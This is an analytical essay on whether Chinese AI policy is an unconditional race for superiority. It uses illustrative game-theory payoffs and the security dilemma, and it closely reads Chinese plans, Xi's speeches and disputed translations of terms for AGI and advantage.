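# Is Chinese AI policy driven by a race for superiority? Official narratives and comparisons with other centralised states

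## What would it mean for China to race unconditionally in AI?

China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the plans, budgets, rules and military programmes that the Communist Party and the government use to promote and control the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first national AI plan in 2017, and Chinese companies now train models that compete with American ones. People in Washington often describe this activity as one side of a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes similar language from the vice-president, the defence secretary, senators of both parties and technology lobbyists. Several of those speakers were arguing against rules for American AI companies.

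Many such arguments assume that China will pursue superiority in AI whatever its rivals do. If that is true, an American slowdown gives China the lead. If China speeds up mainly because the United States does, a slowdown that Beijing could trust might slow both. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but take no position on whether a country should race when it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They argue that nobody can have that certainty.

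### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. A model can stop being frontier AI even if its own abilities stay the same, because more capable models are released.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the American research institute RAND, defines it as a system that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who promises to develop it may only have a versatile chatbot in mind.

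Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

In an AI race, each side speeds up AI development because it fears what would happen if the other led. Heavy spending alone does not make a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state races to AGI when the wish to get there first drives most of its actions on frontier AI. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow everyone else's. They point out that all countries want larger economies, yet nobody speaks of a GDP race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the view that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story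 come almost entirely from the West.

### Parity, leadership in chosen fields and lasting superiority

"Winning" can mean three things. A state may seek parity, with models, chips and military systems about as good as its rival's. It may seek leadership in chosen fields, such as factory robots, and accept second place elsewhere. Or it may seek lasting superiority, a lead that rivals cannot close. The extreme form of lasting superiority is known in the literature as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of its rivals, by military force if necessary.

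Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can keep a lasting lead in AI models. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Knowing that the approach worked was apparently most of what competitors needed. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips, where the advantage lies in factories and undocumented skills. The hardest case for their argument is an AI system that improves itself. They answer that a durable lead would then require exponential gains, while diminishing returns are normal in technology. Their forecast may be right, but a government that doubts it has a reason to race.

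China could pursue some aims in AI unconditionally and others only in response to its rivals. Seeking parity is conditional almost by definition, because the target moves with the rival's progress. A state that is behind has to move fast to reach parity, so from outside it looks just like a state that wants to dominate until it has caught up. Seeking leadership in a chosen field can be unconditional without being much of a threat. For example, a country may want the best factory robots whatever the Americans do about AGI.

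### Two senses of "unconditional"

A state races unconditionally in the first sense if it races regardless of what its rivals do, and in the second if it races however much this harms its other goals. For China, those goals include employment, financial stability, independence from foreign chips and the Party's control of information.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) draws a similar distinction, between how threatening a state thinks its rival is and how much it will give up to be safer. After the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was also more willing to give up other things for security, so it kept the larger army.

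A government can race unconditionally in one sense but not the other. It might push ahead with AI whatever Washington did, but spend only money it could easily spare and take only political risks it could easily bear. Or it might accept any sacrifice to keep racing, but be willing to stop the day its rival stopped. American commentary tends to attribute both kinds of single-mindedness to Beijing at once, though each needs separate evidence.

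### The security dilemma

Jervis's article is the main source for the idea that states can race without wanting to. No authority stands above states to enforce promises, and many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast, trade and colonies. British ministers saw Germany's fleet as purely offensive and often forgot that German trade was already vulnerable to the British navy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later discussion of the theory, credits it with explaining how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

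The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only to be safe can show this through what it buys. This is harder with AI, because the same model can help a hospital write software and help a military unit find weaknesses in an enemy's network. A foreign observer therefore learns little about a state's intentions from the fact that it has trained such a model.

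Rendall and colleagues apply the theory to the United States and China. They argue that the idea that the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the rest could set off an intense security dilemma. They find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as though it is trying to be first, but they add that it may feel compelled to try if belief in the race takes hold.

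### A worked example

The table below uses invented payoffs for illustration. Nobody has measured Beijing's preferences. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for China, and "restrain" means developing frontier AI more slowly than China could.

| China's type | Both restrain | China alone races | Rival alone races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional racer | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional racer | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
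| Follower content to adopt later | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

China has to choose without knowing what the rival will do. Let *p* be the probability, in China's judgement, that the rival will restrain.

- The unconditional racer expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from restraint and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from racing. Racing is one point better whatever *p* is, so this type always races.
- The conditional racer expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Restraint is better only when 1 + 3*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half.
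- The follower expects 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from racing. Restraint is one point better whatever *p* is, so this type never races.

An unconditional racer has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Whether the competition over AI has this form is disputed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, argues that it does not. A conditional racer has the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself, so distrust alone can make the hunt fail.

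The two racers rank the last two columns in the same way. They differ only over whether mutual restraint is better than taking the lead, and official papers may never address that question. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but not if neither did. A historian with only that memorandum could not tell whether Britain would rather have built alone or had neither side build. A reader of Chinese or American plans that never mention mutual restraint has the same problem.

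Even the unconditional racer prefers mutual restraint (3) to mutual racing (2), so it would gain from a treaty that neither side could break. Jervis makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would give up the power to defect if the others lost it too. In the game called Deadlock, however, a player ranks mutual racing above mutual restraint (for example 2, 4, 1, 3 in the order of the table) and would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty. People who say that no bargain with Beijing is possible are in effect describing this type of player. Danger can make such a player more willing to accept restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that is a Deadlock in any single round but in which risk builds up as the race goes on. Two players who always play safe finish with 59 points each. Two who never play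 safe finish with 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so a risk above about 13 per cent leaves them worse off than the cautious pair.

### What turns one type into another

The conditional racer and the follower differ only in the payoff China receives when its rival races alone, which measures how bad it is to come second. Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state that can tolerate being cheated can wait to see what others do. Britain could do this after the Napoleonic Wars because the sea protected it, and it was relaxed about disturbances on the Continent. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait for an aggressor to reveal itself.

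Coming second in AI may be tolerable. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, the country that fails to reach AGI first still receives a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology later. It can also copy the leader. Arbel and Tokson cite a complaint by the American laboratory Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, to train their own models on its answers. But anything that makes catching up harder lowers the follower's payoff, and US export controls on advanced chips are meant to make it harder. If the controls cut the payoff from 3 to 1, the follower becomes a conditional racer. At a payoff of 1, it must believe that its rival will restrain with a probability above one half before it restrains itself. If the payoff drops to −3, that threshold rises to five sixths. The controls may still be worth having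 for other reasons, but they could produce some of the conduct that people cite to justify them.

Beliefs about the prize work in a similar way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing, which are 3, 4, 0 and 2 in the order of the table. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that victory might not bring domination, and they revise the payoffs to 3, 3, 0 and 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct in the strict sense. But on their new numbers racing is never worse than restraint and is better whenever the rival races, so a state would hold back only if it were sure that its rival would too. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further argument that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, can change what the rival does.

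A state's position in the race also affects whether it keeps racing. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When both think that losing control of the technology would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In some cases between these extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. The laggard looks like an unconditional racer, but a wider gap or a greater fear of losing control could lead it to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative shared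 risks could create conditions for cooperation.

If China is behind, its response to an American pause would depend partly on how far behind it is and how dangerous it thinks the technology is. A "type" describes a state's preferences at one time, not its national character.

### When conduct can tell the types apart

While the United States is racing, *p* is close to zero. Both racers then get 2 for racing and 1 for restraint, so both race. A jump in Chinese spending on frontier models during such a period is evidence that China is not the follower, but even a large jump does not show which of the two racers it is. Much of the commentary on Chinese ambitions overlooks this.

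Two kinds of moment are more useful. One is when a rival offers restraint. The answer reveals little unless the offer is believable, because even a conditional racer turns down an offer that it thinks will probably fail. In 2026, heads of American laboratories proposed pacing (deliberate limits on the speed of frontier development), but President Trump played the proposals down, which makes them a doubtful test. Jervis describes two ways to make restraint easier to trust: inspection, which gives warning of cheating, and a series of small exchanges instead of one large bargain, which limits the loss from any single betrayal. A conditional racer should welcome both, while an unconditional racer should like a treaty that binds its rival but dislike inspectors on its own soil.

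The other test, for the second sense of "unconditional", comes when speed conflicts with another goal. Suppose that racing lowers China's payoff by 1.5 points, through lost control over information or through unemployment. The unconditional racer's payoffs from racing fall from 4 and 2 to 2.5 and 0.5, while restraint still brings 3 and 1. It now does better to hold back, whatever the rival does. Only a state that gave those other goals little or no weight would keep racing. Jervis expected the same in arms races, because a state with pressing concerns at home gives up more when it spends on weapons, and so behaves as though it were fairly safe.

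The table sets out what each type should do. The first column assumes a state that is unconditional in both senses.

| Evidence | Unconditional racer | Conditional racer | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Plans make a lasting lead the goal, whatever others do | Plans tie speed to rivals' progress or to foreign controls | Plans stress use, cost and spread through the economy |
| Spending | Heavy state funding of frontier models continues when the rival slows | Frontier funding rises and falls with the rival's | Most money goes to adoption |
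| Military programmes | Forces seek an advantage beyond the needs of defence | Forces match the rival's programmes and would accept mutual limits | Forces buy proven systems later |
| Regulation | Officials waive rules that slow the leading laboratories | Officials relax rules under pressure and restore them when it eases | Officials regulate AI much as they do other products |
| Response to offers | Refuses, or signs and evades, unless neither side can cheat | Asks for verification and tries small reciprocal steps | Accepts readily, and may restrain without an agreement |

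Texts are the weakest evidence in the table, especially those written for foreigners. Jervis notes that any state hoping for cooperation should stress what it would gain from a deal and play down what it would gain by cheating. A state racing unconditionally would say the same things if it wanted its rival to slow down.

Spending and secrecy can show whether a race is on and which countries are racing rather than following, but not why they are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a race to bring large government investment in cutting-edge systems, an end to the free movement of researchers between countries, and fewer models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. In 2025 they saw little of this anywhere.

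States have long judged each other's intent by their military programmes, with mixed results. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, and asked of further armaments, "what then did she want them for?" That was the right question, but asking it can also mislead, because states tend to underestimate how much they frighten others. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, assured senators that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved aggressive intent. The opposite mistake is just as possible. British leaders of the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, took Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances.

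### Who makes AI policy, and which documents bind

"China" is shorthand for many organisations. The Party leadership sets priorities and makes the senior appointments. Its core is the Politburo, a body of about two dozen people, with a smaller Standing Committee under General Secretary Xi Jinping. Party commissions for science and technology, cyberspace and the armed forces coordinate the work below them. The Politburo occasionally holds study sessions, at which an invited expert lectures and Xi speaks. The sessions in October 2018 and April 2025 were on AI. State media publish a summary of each session, which officials throughout the country read to learn what the centre wants.

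The State Council turns priorities into national programmes. One is the AI+ initiative of August 2025, which is meant to put AI to use across the economy, society and government. Four agencies do much of the detailed work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and major investment.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after manufacturing, chips and technical standards.
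- The Ministry of Science and Technology organises state research programmes.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, which doubles as a Party office, polices online content and keeps the registers of algorithms and public chatbots.

These agencies do not all want the same thing. The cyberspace regulator may hold up a product that the industry ministry wants on sale.

Provinces and cities run investment funds, build data centres and subsidise computing, often in competition with one another. Private firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek train many of the leading models, and their plans can easily be mistaken for the government's. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with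 more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence about Alibaba, but it would be evidence about the state only if there were some sign that officials had asked for the plan, paid for it or removed obstacles to it.

Chinese documents also differ in legal force. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee bind everyone. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below them, followed by the rules of individual ministries, which are often titled "measures" or "provisions". The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, issued by the cyberspace regulator and six other agencies, belong to this lowest legal tier, but they are still binding, and regulators can suspend the service of a company that breaks them. Mandatory national standards are also binding, while recommended standards generally bind only where a rule or contract incorporates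 them.

Plans, "opinions" and notices from the Party centre or the State Council normally place no legal duty on companies, but they instruct officials, whose budgets and promotions can depend on the results. A plan may therefore direct more spending than a law. The AI+ initiative took the form of an opinion. Five-year plans, which the National People's Congress approves, label some numerical targets as binding on government and others as expected.

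Speeches, study-session summaries, white papers, diplomatic initiatives and newspaper commentaries are only signals, though the speaker's rank still matters. Officials will act on a phrase from Xi but may ignore the same phrase from a professor at a state think tank. An ambition voiced in a speech is stronger evidence of whether China races unconditionally when it later appears in a funded plan, or when officials loosen a rule to accommodate it.

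## What do China's plans and leaders say about winning in AI?

Seven texts from 2017 to 2026 contain most of what China's leadership has published about its aims in AI. Three are plans that instruct officials: the State Council's AI plan of 2017, the AI+ opinion of 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of 2026. The other four record what Xi Jinping or the Politburo said in 2018, 2023, 2025 and 2026.

### The 2017 plan

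The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, and an English version is available as *Full Translation* (2017). The opening paragraph lists building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI as one of the plan's purposes. The drafters called AI a new focus of international competition, but they referred there only to "the world's major developed countries" and did not single out the United States. They also admitted that China was behind those countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

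| Deadline | Standing China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

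Only the two right-hand columns contain anything officials could count. Those figures imply that the core industry would grow by about 21 per cent a year for a decade, which is ambitious, but they do not measure China's position against other countries. Chinese companies could sell a trillion yuan's worth of AI products while American laboratories pulled further ahead. In July 2026 Xi put the value of China's "core smart economy industries" at a trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, which the change of name makes uncertain, China reached the plan's 2030 figure four years early.

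By 2030 China was also to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", the plan's boldest claim about rank. The English is firmer than the Chinese, because *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major" and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world centre" is also a possible translation. Several countries can reach a "world-leading level" at the same time. But the plan's references to first-mover advantage and to "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" count against the idea that China is content to adopt other people's inventions. It is unclear from the plan whether the drafters wanted parity, leadership in some fields or a lead that nobody could close.

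### The Politburo in 2018, 2023 and 2025

At the Politburo's first study session on AI, on 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of the field and asked for disruptive breakthroughs in theory and tools. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, quotes from the official summary of the session in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), the fullest statement of the case that China is pursuing AGI. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI.

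The word "initiative" recurs in these texts. The State Council called for seizing it in 2017, Xi called for winning it in 2018 and grasping it in 2025, and the 2026 Five-Year Plan again calls for winning it. Having the initiative means being able to act as one chooses without having to react to others. A country can have it without being ahead, provided that nobody can cut off its chips or software. Being ahead is also a good way to get it, and the texts never specify how large a lead would be enough.

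In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy. In one sentence of the meeting summary, it told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence), create an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. According to Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted such systems. The sentence contains no deadline, number or mention of a rival.

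The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published the summary in Chinese and English as *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*. Xi said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He wanted domestic chips and basic software, and listed policies to help, including government procurement, tax and education. He also asked for laws, risk monitoring and an emergency response system. He said China's strengths were its data, its complete range of industries, its many uses for AI and the size of its market. The summary contains no numerical target and does not mention the United States or AGI. Its phrase about gaining an advantage has received a great deal of attention.

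### AI+ and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Four months later the State Council (2025) set targets for using AI in six fields in its *Opinions* on the AI+ initiative: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

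These percentages refer to the uptake of smart devices, not the share of companies or workers that use AI. Elsewhere in the document, the State Council counts AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables as smart devices. The targets do not specify a denominator, so 70 per cent might refer to households, firms or devices sold. If phones count, much of the increase would come from people replacing their old handsets. China could meet the targets whether or not its best model is better than America's.

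In the translation of the *Opinions* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China will "take the lead in achieving" integration in the six fields by 2027, which sounds like a race. An English summary in the state newspaper China Daily, *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), refers only to "significant progress". The original may just mean that these six fields should go first.

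The State Council also asked officials to support research into several technical routes, new model architectures and more efficient training, and it encouraged researchers to explore "uncharted territories", much as Xi had in 2018. But it listed this research among the supporting measures, along with data, computing and open-source software. Neither the targets nor the paragraph on models mentions AGI.

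The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also finds military metaphors and a call to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He notes the similarity to the American AI Action Plan, which aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The comparison supports his point that both governments see AI as a strategic contest, but the American wording is much more explicit about supremacy.

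The plan also directs officials to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, notes that the term does not appear in the government's annual work report, published at the same time. She concludes that the government sees the technology as worth researching but not urgent. "Explore" is a mild verb in documents of this kind. The State Council used it in the AI+ *Opinions* for health assistants and for services that combine human and automated staff, whereas Chorzempa finds that the Five-Year Plan repeatedly uses "accelerate" in its points on AI.

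### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that Xinhua, the state news agency, released in English as *Full text* (2026). He mentioned the United States once, as the place where a workshop had launched the field seventy years earlier. He did not mention AGI. The closest he came was to ask how people should get along with "thinking machines". In the newsletter Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he asked what to do "when machines begin to think". He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

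All his numerical promises were to other countries. China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system, and set up cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese officials usually direct at US export controls.

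Specialists in a later DigiChina *Forum* found both caution and competition in the speech. Rebecca Arcesati writes that it contains Xi's first known reference to the danger of losing control of AI specifically. Kendra Schaefer thinks his support for open-source models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as a bid to compete with Washington over global rules. On her reading, Xi wants to lead in AI adoption and governance, which is a different ambition from building the most powerful model first.

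Xi was speaking to foreign guests in Shanghai, but he had made many of the same points to the Politburo in April 2025, when he called AI a possible "international public good" and spoke of helping poorer countries. The main differences are that he also spoke to the Politburo about the gaps in Chinese technology and the need to gain an advantage, and left both out in Shanghai.

| Text | What is targeted | What is measured | Is the United States named? | Is AGI named? | Is superiority named? |
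|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | World-leading AI by 2030 | Size of industry | Not in the goals | Disputed phrase in a list of theories | "First-mover advantage" |
| 2018 session | Breakthroughs in theory and tools | Nothing | Only "global" competition | No | Winning the initiative |
| 2023 meeting | *Tongyong* AI and risk prevention | Nothing | No | Depends on translation | No |
| 2025 session | Domestic chips and software, applications | Nothing | No | No | "Advantage" or "superiority" |
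| AI+ *Opinions* | Use in six fields | Penetration of devices and agents | No | Not in the targets or the paragraph on models | At most a lead in adoption |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | AI throughout industry, domestic chips | No target for model capability in the specialists' accounts | Only "international competition" | Depends on translation | Winning the "strategic initiative" |
| 2026 speech | Global governance and open source | Aid to other countries | Once, as the birthplace of AI | No | No; Xi rejects a "solo performance" |

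### Two readings of the texts

Johnson argues that AGI has moved from a distant research aim to an explicit policy goal. He describes Beijing's strategy as having two inseparable parts: breakthroughs at the frontier, which give the state its own supply of general AI, and diffusion through the economy, which brings growth and political legitimacy. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to call the policy "pragmatic" and assume that the Party is indifferent to AGI.

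Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke take the opposite view in The Wire China (2025), arguing that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They say that most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, that its top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan Project. In their account, the leaders want AI to help China move away from an economy built on cheap exports. The analysts Matt Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz have likewise found that China has no national AGI target and that its aims for AI are mainly economic. The consultancy Sinolytics agrees in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) that AGI is not an official national goal, but finds that policy discussion of AGI has grown steadily.

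Johnson is right that the documents call for frontier research as well as applications. Xi's repeated calls for breakthroughs in basic theory are hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing cares only about factory robots. But if diffusion is part of the pursuit of AGI, it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI policy that would count against Johnson's thesis. For example, the AI+ *Opinions* include measures on crop breeding and childcare. On Johnson's account these help to sustain the AGI project, while on the other account they are simply meant to improve farming and childcare.

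Johnson also describes a "single, state-directed project", which fits poorly with what the specialists found in the Five-Year Plan. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, even on state-funded work. Charles Sun of Yale writes that the state shapes incentives through procurement and subsidies but does not tell firms to build specific models. Johnson mistakes a company's plans for the government's when he cites the AGI ambitions of Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the "Party-state" now believes.

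The opposing case has gaps too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not say which advisers they mean or how they know what most of them think. The lack of a target is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese planners tend to set numerical targets for things that are easy to count, and nobody knows how to measure progress towards AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also wrote before the March 2026 plan, which at least put *tongyong* AI on the research agenda for the next five years.

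The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. A state can fund AGI research because it might be useful, without racing for AGI. Johnson goes from describing research to describing a race when he writes that China's strategy turns "the AGI race" into a contest between political systems. None of the texts he cites deals with what China would do if the United States slowed down.

### "Zhanling xianji, yingde youshi"

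The strongest-sounding phrase in the 2025 summary is 占领先机、赢得优势 (*zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*). It has at least four English versions:

- CSIS has "take the lead and gain an advantage".
- CSET, in its translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has "seize this critical moment and win superiority".
- Johnson has "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".
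- China Daily, in the subheading to Cao (2025), *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, has "gain first-mover advantage, secure competitive edge".

*Zhanling* means to occupy or capture, as an army occupies a town. *Xianji* is an opportunity open to those who move early, and *yingde* means to win. *Youshi* can mean anything from a company's edge over its competitors to superior numbers on a battlefield, which is how CSET arrived at "superiority". CSET goes further in its introduction, writing that Xi stressed "achieving superiority in AI". But in the first paragraph of the same summary, Xi wants to make full use of the *youshi* of the new national system. CSIS translates this as "advantages", and "superiority" would sound odd there.

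Johnson relies heavily on the phrase. Xi spoke three months after DeepSeek released R1, which many people saw as China's first credible frontier model. Johnson notes that Xi asked for advances in basic theory and for control over the whole range of technology, from chips to governance. A government interested only in applications would have little need for new theory. Johnson concludes that Xi wants an advantage "across all domains" and that the session was a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon".

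The economic reading draws on the rest of the sentence, which makes the phrase a condition: if China is to gain the advantage, it must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. Xi had just named basic theory and core technologies among China's weak points, and he went on to talk about chips and software that China has to import. (CSET's online translation omits the sentence about weak points, which makes the call for superiority sound more confident than it does in Chinese.) On this reading, Xi is telling officials what they must fix in order to compete. The summary's title, which calls for an emphasis on applications, supports this reading. So do the strengths he listed, which are all more useful for spreading AI than for inventing it.

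The second reading fits the passage better, though it doesn't fully account for *xianji*. The word implies getting there early, which is more than catching up, so Xi evidently wants China to be ahead in at least some parts of AI. Johnson's "tacit endorsement" is much harder to find in the text, because nothing in the sentence distinguishes AGI from better chips or industrial software. The phrase also leaves open whom the advantage would be over, how long it should last and what China should sacrifice for it. Xi could have used it whether he wanted China to race unconditionally or only under certain conditions.

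### AGI or general-purpose AI

*Tongyong* (通用) means "general" or "in common use", and *rengong zhineng* (人工智能) is the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. Heide notes that translators render the full expression as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

Readers interpreted the 2023 Politburo sentence differently. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported in English that the Politburo wanted attention paid to AGI. According to Heide, the state-run Economic Daily defined the term as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, which is a high standard but does not mention human ability. A Chinese brokerage's note to investors, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注* (2023) ("What deserves attention in the Politburo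 meeting"), took it to mean AGI, which it described as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. But it expected the policy to help sell consumer products, and recommended smart cars, smart appliances and smart care for the elderly.

Commentators have the same disagreement about the Five-Year Plan. Paul Triolo, in the March 2026 forum, writes that the plan proposes to explore "artificial general intelligence". Costigan, in the same forum, translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and says that it refers to the range of uses, not to human-like intelligence. Her distinction is too sharp, given how the brokerage understood the word. An article on Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also defines it as a system that can set and complete its own tasks in complex, changing surroundings, and describes today's large models as a foundation for reaching it.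 Moreover, Chinese companies were already selling many general-purpose models by March 2026, so the plan would not need to explore paths to them. Its drafters probably meant something more advanced. The 2023 sentence is more ambiguous, because ChatGPT was new and Chinese companies had yet to build a general-purpose chatbot that matched it.

Johnson traces the goal of AGI back to the 2017 plan, quoting a phrase he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The 2017 *Full Translation* renders the same phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", part of the first of eight items in a box of basic theories. Later in his article, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of naming AGI, although the phrase he quoted contains the Chinese term for it. Another passage in the plan supports his view better. In it, the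 State Council asked for research on combined human and machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That is a striking ambition for 2017, although these systems would still include humans.

Johnson's argument is weaker where he treats any general model as a step towards AGI. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models" (*tongyong da moxing*) and models for particular industries. Here *tongyong* plainly means "not specialised", but Johnson takes the meeting as a signal that AGI had become part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He similarly describes the AI+ targets as "AGI-linked" and says that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation. The State Council itself wrote about agents, smart devices and an intelligent economy. Johnson's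 chronology would still hold if "AGI" were replaced with "general-purpose AI" throughout his article, but the article would be much less alarming.

### From local programmes to central intent

Much of Johnson's remaining evidence comes from cities and provinces with programmes for *tongyong* AI. He treats local governments as test sites for the central government's goals, and so takes their activity as evidence of those goals. This inference holds only if local officials were acting on central instructions, and if those instructions were about AGI as the term is used in English.

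The city of Beijing comes closest to meeting both conditions. It issued its measures on general AI within weeks of the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, and Heide treats them as guidelines for carrying out the new policy. The measures supported research on reasoning, on systems that act independently and on alternative routes to general AI. The city even showed interest in "intent alignment", which means making a model do what people intend. But much of the programme dealt with shortages of computing power and training data, which hold back any company that trains large models, whether or not it hopes to reach AGI.

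Johnson's best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the backing of the central ministries for science and education. Its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI on almost any translation, and it opened three years before the Politburo used the term. The institute shows that central ministries support AGI research, but not that AGI is central to national strategy, because governments support many research institutes whose goals are not.

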